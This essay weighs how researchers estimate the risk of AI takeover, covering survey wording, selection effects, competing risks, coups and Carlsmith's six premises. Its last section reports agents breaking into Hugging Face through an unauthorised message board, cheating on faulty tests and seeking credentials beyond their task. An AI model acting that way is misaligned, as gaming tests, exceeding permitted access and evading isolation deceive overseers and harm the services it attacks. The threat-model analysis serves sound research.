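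This casts doubt on the best evidence about how the field divided the risk in 2020. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey offered six categories (five scenarios and "other scenarios"), so an equal division gives each 16.7%. The average answers for the five scenarios were between 15% and 18%. Misaligned AI drove three of the six categories, so an equal division gives those three a combined 50%, which was also the median answer. If the survey had offered a single scenario for misaligned AI and split misuse into bioweapons, cyberattacks and coups, respondents might have given misaligned AI a much smaller share.

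We can't conclude that respondents divided 100% by six, because few individual answers were even, and strong but conflicting views can average out to equal shares even if no one is drawn to them. But respondents typically had little confidence in their answers, and uncertain people are the most likely to rely on the list. Their "about half" is therefore weak evidence of takeover's share, and it may be too high or too low.

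The survey's list couldn't have affected the level directly, because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened, but the wording of a direct question about takeover could. "Will AI take over by 2100?" has two possible answers, which pulls people towards 50%. Most people put the risk well below that, so the pull would generally raise their estimates. It would affect a sceptic who says 2% as well as a safety researcher who says 25%, so it can't by itself explain why they disagree.

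### Wording effects among AI researchers

The surveys of machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, offer more direct evidence about wording. The 5% median from 2023 was for advances in AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. When the question specified that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI systems, the median was 10%. The 2022 survey had the same medians.

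The second event can't be more probable than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. Support theory predicts this kind of mistake because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Losing control of AI is also close to takeover as AI safety researchers describe it, so this is evidence that describing AI risk in the field's usual terms can raise estimates of its level.

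The doubling of the median probably overstates the effect of wording. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. The means in 2023 were much closer, at about 16% and 19%. The two questions also went to partly different groups of respondents, so the difference doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Even if wording does double estimates, it would turn 2% into 4%, far short of 25%.

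Wording made a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will be able to replace human workers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about occupations instead of tasks, they gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but the difference between them seems too small to justify a 69-year gap. Someone who expects such systems in 2116 has much less reason to fear a takeover by 2100 than someone who expects them in 2047. The wording of a question could therefore alter an estimate of takeover risk even if the question doesn't mention danger.

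### Who joins the field

If worried people are more likely to join the field, its average estimate can be too high even when mistakes cancel out among everyone who has considered the question. Suppose 300 people have looked at the same evidence, which supports a 10% chance of takeover. They make mistakes in both directions, so 100 of them say 2%, 100 say 8% and 100 say 20%, and their average is the correct 10%. If 2 people from the first group join the field, 8 from the second and 20 from the third, the 30 members have an average estimate of 15.6% and a median of 20%.

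Selection has made the group unrepresentative without changing how any of its members reason. The members who say 20% already overestimated the risk before they joined, and those who say 8% still slightly underestimate it. An outsider who treats the group's average as a measurement of the risk will overestimate it. Asking every member to subtract a few points wouldn't fix this, because it would make the 8% estimates even less accurate.

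The same process can raise the group's average estimate of takeover's share of the risk. Someone who is very worried about AI but thinks coups are more likely than takeover may work on democratic institutions, and someone who is mainly worried about engineered viruses may join a biosecurity group. If AI safety organisations survey their own staff, they will miss many of the people who would have given takeover a smaller share.

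People also leave the field, which makes changes of mind harder to see. Most respondents to the 2020 survey had become less worried about the superintelligence scenario, but people whose worry had fallen so far that they changed careers were no longer there to answer. The survey may therefore have missed the largest reductions, and a field's average level of worry can stay high partly because people who stop worrying leave.

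The strength of the selection effect depends on how a survey recruits its respondents. This was the issue in the dispute over invitations to the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. Selection is weaker in a survey that asks every author at a large machine learning conference, though people who care about AI risk may still be more likely to reply.

### How many opinions a consensus contains

Deferring to pessimists raises a group's estimate of the level of takeover risk, and deferring to optimists lowers it. Newcomers can also copy how someone weighs one risk against another, for example by adopting a mentor's view that misuse is a distraction. So a critic who attributes an estimate to deference has to know whom people copied and what that person believed.

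Copying a good forecaster can make a newcomer's estimate more accurate, but it adds nothing to what the group knows. If a hundred people copy one person's estimate, they provide only one independent opinion, even if they all sincerely believe it.

Most real cases lie somewhere between copying and independence, and statistics offers a way to describe them. Assume that everyone's estimate is equally reliable, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors. When ρ is 0 the errors are independent, so averaging more people cancels more of them out. When ρ is 1 everyone makes the same error, and averaging doesn't help at all. For n people, the average is as reliable as the average of this many independent estimates:

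n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even modest copying makes a large group much less informative than it looks. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, a thousand people are only slightly more informative than three independent forecasters. People who never copy each other can also have correlated errors if they have read the same books or relied on the same misleading experiment. The correlations in the table are invented, and finding the real one for takeover estimates would require knowing how wrong those estimates are.

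Correlated opinions weaken appeals to consensus on every side. If most researchers at a company dismiss takeover risk because its chief scientist does, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had each reached that view independently. But the correlation doesn't show whether either side's shared estimate is too high or too low.

### Experts and superforecasters

The best-known comparison of specialists' and outsiders' forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants were specialists in various dangers and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to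 persuade one another, but the two groups hardly converged.

These estimates are for extinction, not takeover. If AI could cause extinction only through takeover, and Redwood Research's guess of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover were right, the two medians would imply takeover risks of 12% and 1.6%. This conversion is rough because the participants may have held quite different views of what happens to people after a takeover.

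Critics can reasonably cite the gap of about eight times between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates as a sign that the field's estimates are inflated. Superforecasters didn't choose a career because they feared AI, and they have a record of judging probabilities well. But that record comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may be poor preparation for judging an unprecedented technology over most of a century. The experts knew more about AI but had more reason to find their own subject important, and the tournament didn't show which group was closer to the truth.

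A similar gap appears for nuclear war. The nuclear experts' median probability of extinction was about 0.55%, again about eight times the superforecasters' median of about 0.07%. Nuclear experts have no figure like Yudkowsky to defer to and no founding story about superintelligence. The gap on AI may therefore owe less to the particular history of AI safety than to something specialists in many dangers share, such as selection, long attention to one subject or greater knowledge of how things go wrong.

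Months of discussion with AI experts during the tournament did not substantially raise the superforecasters' estimates. This is also evidence against one simple version of the critics' case, that exposure to detailed takeover scenarios is enough to produce a high estimate. Perhaps the scenarios raise estimates only among people who are already inclined to believe them or who have not yet formed a view.

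### What happens when experts read about the danger

An experiment by Field comes closer to testing whether emphasis itself changes opinions. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning or AI safety, and 111 took part, most of them academics. They rated nine statements about AI, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a short passage, which Field assigned at random. Three of the passages were the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of alignment fears, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future, and Bill Joy's warning about several technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level systems.

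Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were too small for Field to rule out chance. Even Aschenbrenner's dramatic scenario produced about the same response as the magazine article. This is some evidence that a vivid story doesn't easily change an expert's mind. Participants were assigned at random, so selection can't explain the result.

The experiment was small, though, and the reading took less than five minutes. Only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Years of work among people who discuss takeover every day might shift estimates even if a few pages don't. Participants also rated their agreement with statements instead of giving probabilities. For example, 77% of the experts agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but a person who strongly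 agrees with that statement could think takeover 5% likely or 60% likely.

Field found larger differences between people than between readings. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers' agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a single fellowship in Cambridge, so their average may not represent safety researchers in general.

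Experts more familiar with the field's ideas also tended to be more concerned. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. A critic could equally say that reading the research makes people worry, or that worried people are more likely to read it.

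The correlations are too weak to support a sweeping version of either explanation. Familiarity with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so most of the disagreement remains among people who know the idea equally well.

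Of these effects, wording has the most direct evidence from AI researchers, although the question in Grace's survey covered extinction and disempowerment rather than takeover specifically. The tournament and Field's survey show differences that selection or deference could produce, but they don't isolate either one. For availability, anchoring and incomplete lists, the critics have to rely on studies of other subjects, such as causes of death and broken-down cars, and Pachur's results weaken the case for applying the availability evidence to AI risk.

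A training programme could test directly whether long attention to a risk inflates people's estimates of it. It could ask newcomers for the probabilities of takeover and of a catastrophe from misuse, randomly assign half to study takeover and half to study misuse for six months, and then ask again. If attention inflates estimates, each group's estimate of the risk it studied should rise more than the other group's estimate of the same risk. But participants would also learn facts about the risk they studied, so the organisers would have to ask them what changed their minds before calling the difference a bias.

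## What correcting the division does to the takeover probability

Suppose the critics are right that people in AI safety give takeover too large a share of AI risk. Ana, the invented forecaster, splits her 40% total into 30% for takeover and 10% for all other AI catastrophes. She comes to agree that she has neglected coups and engineered pandemics, and lowers takeover's share from 75% to 50%. She still doesn't know what her probability of takeover should be, because takeover could be half of many different totals.

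| What Ana does | Takeover | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Keeps her total | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Keeps her takeover estimate | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Keeps her estimate for other causes | 10% | 10% | 20% |

A critic who tells Ana to lower her 30% therefore has to explain why she can't just add the neglected catastrophes to her total and become more worried about AI overall.

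### Which number to keep

Perhaps Ana started with the total. She might have thought about how well people have handled other powerful technologies, settled on a 40% chance that AI would end in disaster, and only then asked what form the disaster would take. Her reasons for the 40% aren't specific to takeover or coups, so learning that she divided it badly gives her no reason to change the total. She should move 10 points from takeover to other causes.

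She should also keep her total if she finds that she put some catastrophes in the wrong category. She might notice that in a third of the scenarios behind her 30%, an executive has secretly made the AI loyal to himself. Those scenarios are power concentration, so takeover falls to 20%, other causes rise to 20%, and the total stays at 40%.

Alternatively, Ana may have built her takeover estimate from claims about AI. She might think there is a 75% chance that companies build systems capable of seizing power, a 50% chance that such systems would be misaligned and try to seize it, and an 80% chance that they would succeed (0.75 × 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.30). If she then learns that armies plan to replace soldiers with robots that obey a single commander, she has a reason to raise her estimate for coups but not to lower any of those three figures, so her total should rise.

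To lower her probability of takeover without changing her probabilities for other causes, she would need evidence against one of the three claims. For example, experiments might show that AI systems rarely develop hidden goals, or that monitors reliably catch the ones that do.

The critics' story mostly supports a higher total. They say that the field described takeover in detail and neglected the alternatives, and someone who has never thought about coups has probably left most of their probability out of her total, though perhaps not all of it. People who see an incomplete list of causes tend to assign some of the missing causes' probability to the listed ones, as they did with the cars that wouldn't start. If 4 of Ana's 30 points belong to catastrophes she hadn't considered separately, takeover falls to 26%. If takeover's share of the total is 50%, other causes then rise to 26% and the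 total to 52%.

If takeover's share of the total risk were small enough, Ana would have to lower her takeover estimate whatever her reasons for it. The total can't exceed 100%, so the probability of takeover can't exceed its share. If the critics convinced her that the share was 20%, she would have to give up her 30% estimate even if she thought an AI catastrophe was certain. She would also have to lower it at a share of 50% if she had good reason to think the total was no higher than 45%, because the probability of takeover could then be at most 22.5%. Critics could therefore support their inference by arguing for a limit on the total, but they would need evidence about how dangerous AI is as a whole.

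### When one catastrophe prevents another

Ana can add her estimates for takeover and other causes only if they already account for some catastrophes preventing others. If an engineered pandemic kills everyone in 2050, no AI can seize power from humans in 2070. Statisticians call such events competing risks.

*Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) explains how to calculate the probabilities of competing risks from their hazards. A hazard is the rate at which an event happens among those to whom nothing has happened yet. For takeover, it is roughly the chance of one this year, given that there has been no catastrophe so far. Suppose this is 0.48% a year for 75 years, which adds up to 36%, or 0.36. If no other catastrophe were possible, the probability of takeover over the 75 years would be 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. This is less than 36% because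 the hazard in later years matters only if no takeover has happened earlier.

Let a be the summed hazard of takeover and b the summed hazard of all other AI catastrophes. If both hazards are constant:

probability that takeover happens first = a ÷ (a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)))

The fraction is takeover's share of the risk, and the part in brackets is the total.

| Hazard of takeover | Hazard of other causes | Takeover's share | Total | Probability of takeover |
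|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.10 | 78% | 37% | 29% |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% | 51% | 26% |

Other causes have become more than three times as dangerous and takeover's share has fallen from 78% to 50%, but the probability of takeover has fallen by only about three points. Since the AI systems' motives and abilities haven't changed, this drop comes entirely from futures in which another catastrophe happens first.

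Koller and colleagues illustrate the same effect with an imaginary drug trial. Without treatment, the hazard of death from the disease under study, such as lung cancer, is twice the hazard of death from all other causes. One drug halves the hazard from the disease and leaves the hazard from other causes unchanged. In the long run, other causes account for half of deaths among treated patients, compared with a third among the untreated, because more treated patients live long enough to die of something else. Similarly, vaccines that made engineered pandemics harmless would slightly raise the probability of AI takeover, but this would be no reason to oppose them.

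The size of the effect also depends on timing. Suppose both summed hazards are 0.36, but all the danger from other causes comes before any AI can seize power. Another catastrophe then has a 30% chance of happening first, so takeover is possible in only 70% of futures and its probability is 21% (0.70 × 0.30). If all the danger of takeover comes first, its probability is 30%. Someone who fears bioweapons in the next five years and takeover in the 2040s should therefore lower their takeover estimate more to account for competing risks than someone who expects the opposite order.

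### Why researchers lowered their estimates of superintelligence

In the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Competing risks offer one explanation. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who ran the survey, pointed out that respondents might have come to expect other scenarios to happen first. They could have done so without finding a fast takeoff, or any of the scenario's other premises, less plausible, so their lower probabilities don't necessarily mean they retreated from the founders' argument.

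If respondents had stopped believing the premises, they had found a fault in the founders' reasoning, and anyone who relied on it should also consider a lower estimate. If they only expected something else to happen first, then in any future that lasted long enough for someone to build a hostile superintelligence, it would be as dangerous as they had always thought.

Competing risks can reduce a scenario's share of the total risk much more easily than its absolute probability. Suppose a respondent starts with a hazard of 0.36 for the superintelligence scenario and 0.10 for everything else. Halving the scenario's share, from 78% to 39%, requires the hazard of everything else to rise to 0.56, which lowers the scenario's probability only from 29% to 24%. Halving the probability this way would require the hazard of everything else to reach almost 1.9, which implies an 89% chance of some AI catastrophe.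 So a respondent who had halved her absolute probability while remaining fairly hopeful about AI had probably changed her mind about the scenario itself.

The survey's published results don't show how far respondents lowered their estimates, or whether they were thinking of the share or the level. The results also concern only one kind of takeover. A respondent who shifted 10 percentage points of probability from a single superintelligence to the survey's scenario of many influence-seeking AIs would have counted among the 69%, although her overall probability of takeover hadn't changed.

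A follow-up survey could separate the two explanations by asking how likely the superintelligence scenario would be if no other catastrophe happened first. Respondents who had only become more worried about other dangers should give the answer they would have given in their first year. Those who no longer believed the founders' argument should give a lower probability.

### Superhuman AI as a common premise

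The calculations above changed the hazard of other causes and left the hazard of takeover alone, but in practice the two may change together. Medical estimates of how long patients would live if one cause of death disappeared often assume that the causes are independent. Koller and colleagues warn that this assumption is often unrealistic and can't be tested. They give the example of a world in which nobody dies of lung cancer. If a new chemotherapy were the reason, we would have no reason to expect fewer deaths from heart disease, but if people had stopped smoking, heart disease would kill fewer people too.

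Superhuman AI is a shared cause of AI takeover and coups, as smoking is of lung cancer and heart disease. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the two threats in parallel steps.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humanity develops superhuman AI | Humanity develops superhuman AI |
| 2 | The AI is misaligned and seeks power | A small group controls the AI |
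| 3 | The AI seizes power for itself | The AI seizes power for the group |

Evidence about whether superhuman AI will be built can change the probability of both outcomes without changing how the risk divides between them. Suppose that Ana's 10% for other causes is all from coups, and that she thinks there is an 80% chance of superhuman AI by 2100. If she learns that the chance is 40%, takeover falls to 15% and coups to 5%, but takeover's share of the risk is still 75%. So if the founders' enthusiasm for superintelligence made people too confident that anyone would build it, their estimates of takeover would be too high even if they had divided the risk correctly.

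Evidence about how an AI could seize power can also affect both estimates. Davidson and colleagues think their detailed coup scenarios largely carry over to takeover, since hacking military robots or designing new weapons would help an AI whoever it was working for. If Ana corrects her neglect of coups by studying these scenarios, and becomes convinced that a few people with superhuman AI could defeat an army, she should probably raise her estimate of takeover too. Her estimate for coups might rise more, so takeover's share could fall while its level rose.

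The two threats differ mainly in who directs the AI, and evidence about this can make one threat more likely and the other less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can't carry out elaborate plans with an AI unless it reliably does what they want. Better alignment would therefore make takeover less likely but make it easier for someone to use AI to dominate everyone else.

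Suppose that superhuman AI is certain to arrive and has a 50% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, there is a 60% chance that it takes over, and if it is aligned, there is a 20% chance that people misuse it catastrophically. These figures give Ana's 30% for takeover (0.50 × 0.60) and 10% for other causes (0.50 × 0.20). If alignment turns out to be easier than expected and the chance of misalignment is only 25%, both probabilities become 15%. Takeover's share is then the 50% that the critics wanted. Its level has also halved, a larger fall than when Ana kept her total, but the fall comes from the discovery about alignment and not from anything about the founders' interests.

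Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't regard this trade-off as inevitable. An AI aligned with everyone's interests, rather than its owner's, might avoid both dangers. A partly aligned AI might pose both, because it could be obedient enough to help someone cause a catastrophe and still be likely to seize power later. But they argue that many current training methods do make misuse easier. For example, training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more useful to someone who wants dangerous information, and companies have not been able to make models refuse such requests reliably.

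A coup could also lead to a takeover. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the full report behind the post by Davidson and colleagues, considers leaders who attempt a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal. Such a coup might succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power for themselves.

### Whether a coup would prevent a takeover

Readers of the post disagreed about how much a successful coup would reduce the remaining risk of AI takeover. The disagreement began with the claim, in a footnote, that work on coups would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A commenter replied that a coup might then be good on balance, because it might end the race to build AI and with it most of the danger of AI takeover. If a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys all of it, a coup that rules out AI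 takeover raises the future's expected value whenever the probability of AI takeover would otherwise be above 10%.

The commenter's calculation holds only if coups are just as likely in futures that were heading for AI takeover as in futures that were heading for neither. Finnveden, a co-author of the post who works at Redwood Research, doubted this. He agreed that the risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a coup, partly because the race within that country would be over and partly because the coup would be evidence that alignment works. Someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily use other people to keep it in check, because most people oppose the coup. If the AI still hands that person power, alignment is probably working, and AI takeover was unlikely in that future anyway.

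Another participant thought the remaining risk might not be much lower. Countries would still be racing each other, and a misaligned AI that had used a human ruler to take over one country might keep him in place while it gained more power. A successful coup would also show that the world had neglected precautions, such as audits and information security, that also help prevent AI takeover. Finnveden replied that a country with AI good enough for a coup might soon be able to end the international race, though not if its rivals were close behind.

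These positions imply different corrections to a takeover estimate. Suppose that without coups, 30 of 100 possible futures end in AI takeover. Now suppose coups succeed in 10 of the 100.

- If coups happen at random and always prevent takeover, they replace about 3 takeovers, and 27 remain.
- If they happen mostly where alignment is working, as Finnveden expects, they might replace only 1, and 29 remain.
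- If they happen at random but the AI later overthrows the new ruler in 5 of the 10, there are 32 takeovers.

Taking coups more seriously could therefore raise or lower the probability of takeover. Part of the difference comes from how takeovers are classified, which doesn't affect who eventually rules. Finnveden asked how to classify a future in which the AI is almost certain to end up in charge but finds it convenient to let a human leader think he is. Counting that as a human takeover makes AI takeover look likely after a coup, while counting it as an AI takeover from the start makes human takeovers look much safer.

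The participants agreed more about what to do. Finnveden warned that anyone who thinks human takeover is much less bad than AI takeover should check how each measure against coups affects the risk of AI takeover. A further reply listed several measures that should reduce both risks. A possible exception was putting all advanced AI development into a single project, which the reply's author guessed would make human takeover more likely and misaligned AI takeover less likely.

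### The order of the questions

A forecaster's division of the risk can be easy to misread. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives his estimates in sequence. He defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Given companies' current safety efforts, he thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross this point will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate humanity, he gives a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential.

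The 30% applies only to the 80% of futures in which AI hasn't eliminated humanity, so the total is 44%:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

Alexander gives elimination a 20% chance and the other outcomes 24%, which is 30% of the remaining 80%. Elimination therefore has 45% of the total (20 ÷ 44). Someone who compares the 20% directly with the 30% might think he considers the other outcomes 1.5 times as likely as elimination. If he had started with the other outcomes, the same beliefs would have given 24% for those, and then a 26% chance of elimination if they didn't happen (20 ÷ 76). A reader who compared those two numbers might think he considered elimination the likelier of the two.

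Swapping the questions without adjusting the answers would change the beliefs his answers imply. If the other outcomes had a 30% chance, and elimination had a 20% chance in the remaining 70% of futures, the probability of elimination would be 14%. The total would still be 44%, but elimination's share of it would fall from 45% to 32%. Critics who think a forecaster gives takeover too large a share should therefore first convert all the answers into absolute probabilities.

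They should also check what each answer covers. Alexander's additional 30% includes regimes with abhorrent values, nuclear war, bioweapons, and partly misaligned AIs that limit humanity's future for their own reasons. Some of the AI cases could count as takeovers, and if those made up a third of the 24 points, takeover would have a probability of 28% and a share of 64%. He also thinks that most successful coups would probably turn out fine, because a secure dictator in a world of plenty would have little reason to be brutal. Anyone who counts every permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe would have to add those coups, which would raise the total and reduce takeover's share.

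Alexander also guesses that during a 30-year pause in AI development, there would be a 5% chance each that humanity would destroy itself with bioweapons, with nuclear weapons or through some kind of social decline, or about 15% altogether. Even if the pause did nothing to improve alignment, the probability that AI eliminates humanity would fall from 20% to 17% (0.85 × 0.20), because humanity might destroy itself before building it. He nevertheless thinks a pause would probably be worthwhile, partly because it might reduce other dangers such as dictatorship.

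If a critic persuaded Alexander that he had underestimated coups, he could raise his additional 30% to 50%. The total would rise to 60% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50) and elimination's share would fall from 45% to 33%. The probability of elimination would stay at 20%, because he estimates it first.

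## Takeover estimates with stated premises, and the evidence since

An estimate like Alexander's, which he makes before considering coups or bioweapons, still needs reasons behind it. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the reasons for his own estimate in unusual detail while working at the funder Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides the danger into six premises and gives each a probability, so anyone who thinks his total is too high can point to the premise they dispute.

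### Carlsmith's six premises

The six premises are about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. Each premise has a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Why it might be false |
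|---|---|---|
| 1. People become able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised systems might do the same work |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
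| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller accidents may prompt people to act in time |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may contain the damage |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems might create a good future anyway |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the total:

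0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

The first five premises describe a takeover, and the product of their probabilities is also about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit the premises, such as one by a system that somebody built out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

He warned readers to hold these numbers very lightly. The lowest probabilities he found reasonable gave a total of about 1%, and the highest gave about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest increases to three premises would have been enough, since raising the first to 85% and the third and fifth to 50% gives a total of 10.5%.

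None of Carlsmith's premises compares takeover with misuse. He leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people, and he doesn't discuss whether working on takeover is more valuable than working on other problems. If a critic convinced him that he had badly underestimated the risk of engineered pandemics, he would have learnt nothing about how hard it is to train an AI that doesn't seek power. So a story about why the field studied takeover rather than misuse doesn't directly affect any of his six probabilities.

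His argument also doesn't require several of the founders' assumptions, such as a sudden jump in what AI can do or a single system that dominates the world. Many competing systems could leave humans just as powerless. A reader who no longer believes in the fast takeoff debated in 2008 can still accept all six premises.

### How the field's history could still affect the numbers

Carlsmith had doubts about the argument, which he called "outside view" doubts because they don't depend on finding a flaw in any premise. His picture of the future struck him as very specific, and he suspected that such pictures usually turn out wrong. His other doubt is close to the critics' story. The people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, nearly all of whom were in that group because they worried about it. He expected this to have influenced his thinking in ways unrelated to the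 truth.

Carlsmith tried to allow for both doubts in his probabilities, though only "hazily". A critic who lowers Carlsmith's 5% estimate after learning who his friends are may be repeating a correction that Carlsmith already made. But Carlsmith couldn't measure his friends' influence, so his correction may have been much too small or too large.

This influence could have affected any of the numbers. The 65% for the first premise comes from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research by his employer. He admitted he hadn't thought much about the sixth premise. For the others he gives reasons on both sides, but they don't justify choosing 40% over 30% for the third premise. Small distortions also compound when the estimates are multiplied. If his surroundings raised the odds he gave to the third, fourth and fifth premises by half, the undistorted figures would be about 31%, 55%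 and 31%, and the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%.

The field's history may also have influenced which premises Carlsmith chose. He begins with the idea that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, and he cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom among earlier writers on the danger. A historian of nuclear power might have included a separate premise that governments fail to restrict the technology. Carlsmith considers this, and points out that nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. But readers might think about it more carefully if they had to assign it a probability.

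Other critics think the method makes his total too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product too much. If the right probability for each of six premises is 90%, the correct total is 53%, but a cautious person who gives each of them 80% gets 26%.

It is also hard to imagine that all the earlier premises are true. By the fifth premise, misaligned AI has already done more damage than six Hurricane Katrinas, which means that companies failed to build safe systems and that people didn't respond well enough to earlier warnings. Someone who fully pictured that world might give humanity a worse chance of recovering than someone who didn't. Another complaint is that the argument treats safety as the default, because it asks how many things must go wrong for humanity to lose power.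 If it asked instead how many things must go right, the same reader might estimate a higher risk.

Carlsmith checked for such effects by rewriting the argument twice, once with three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and once as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe. Both versions again gave about 5%, but he conceded that this was a weak test because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also pointed out that a shorter argument can obscure how many separate things have to happen.

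### Reasoned estimates and borrowed ones

Reviewers who worked through the same premises reached very different estimates of the risk, so the premises alone don't determine the number. Ben Garfinkel, who criticised the field's deference to Yudkowsky, put the risk at 0.4%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it above 77%, almost 200 times as high. Both men had spent years around the field's arguments.

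But the premises make such a disagreement easier to investigate. If two reviewers differ mainly about whether training can remove unwanted goals, they can look at experiments on training. If they differ about whether people could recover from a $1 trillion accident, they can study how governments have handled other disasters. A critic who distrusts Soares's number more than Garfinkel's because Soares worked at the institute Yudkowsky helped to found could examine Soares's reasons for each premise and check which of them depend on Yudkowsky's authority.

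Someone who says 25% only because her colleagues do has no premises to go back to. If she learns that they were all copying one of the founders, that debunking story removes her whole basis for the number. The same discovery might lead Carlsmith to adjust a few of his probabilities, but it wouldn't affect his reasons for thinking people want AI systems that can plan.

Listing the premises isn't enough to give a person independent support for an estimate. Someone who copies all six of Carlsmith's probabilities without thinking about them relies on his judgment as much as someone who copies only his final 5%.

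### What AI systems have done since 2021

Carlsmith wrote before anyone could observe large groups of capable AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises so that they could pass by cheating.

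An experiment can show more clearly what makes such behaviour spread. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass. The instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the test, but they could report the fault. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents who saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work.

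The founders' interests can't explain why these agents cheated, although they may explain why people were ready to investigate. How strongly the results support a high estimate depends on which of Carlsmith's premises they bear on.

The results support the idea that AI systems can plan and that people want them to. The agents in the attack assigned each other tasks, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. As Vaid notes, businesses and scientists already use agents that act with little human direction. But planning a break-in over a few days takes much less ability than outmanoeuvring governments for years.

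**Difficulty of alignment.** Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before a company deployed a system. Vaid's results weaken that expectation, because a company that tested these agents one at a time would have found that they rarely cheated and looked attractive to deploy. Most would then have broken the rule once they saw an accepted cheat. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that companies can't yet reliably train agents to stay within a task. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and still took part. However, about 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

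**Damaging power-seeking.** In the hour when the most agents joined the attack, 66 of 100 agents showed interest in gaining computing infrastructure or login details beyond what they needed for an immediate step. This resembles Carlsmith's prediction that systems will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. However, an AI model did the counting, and METR didn't have time to check it carefully. The damage was also far below $1 trillion, and cheating on a programming test isn't an attempt to gain power.

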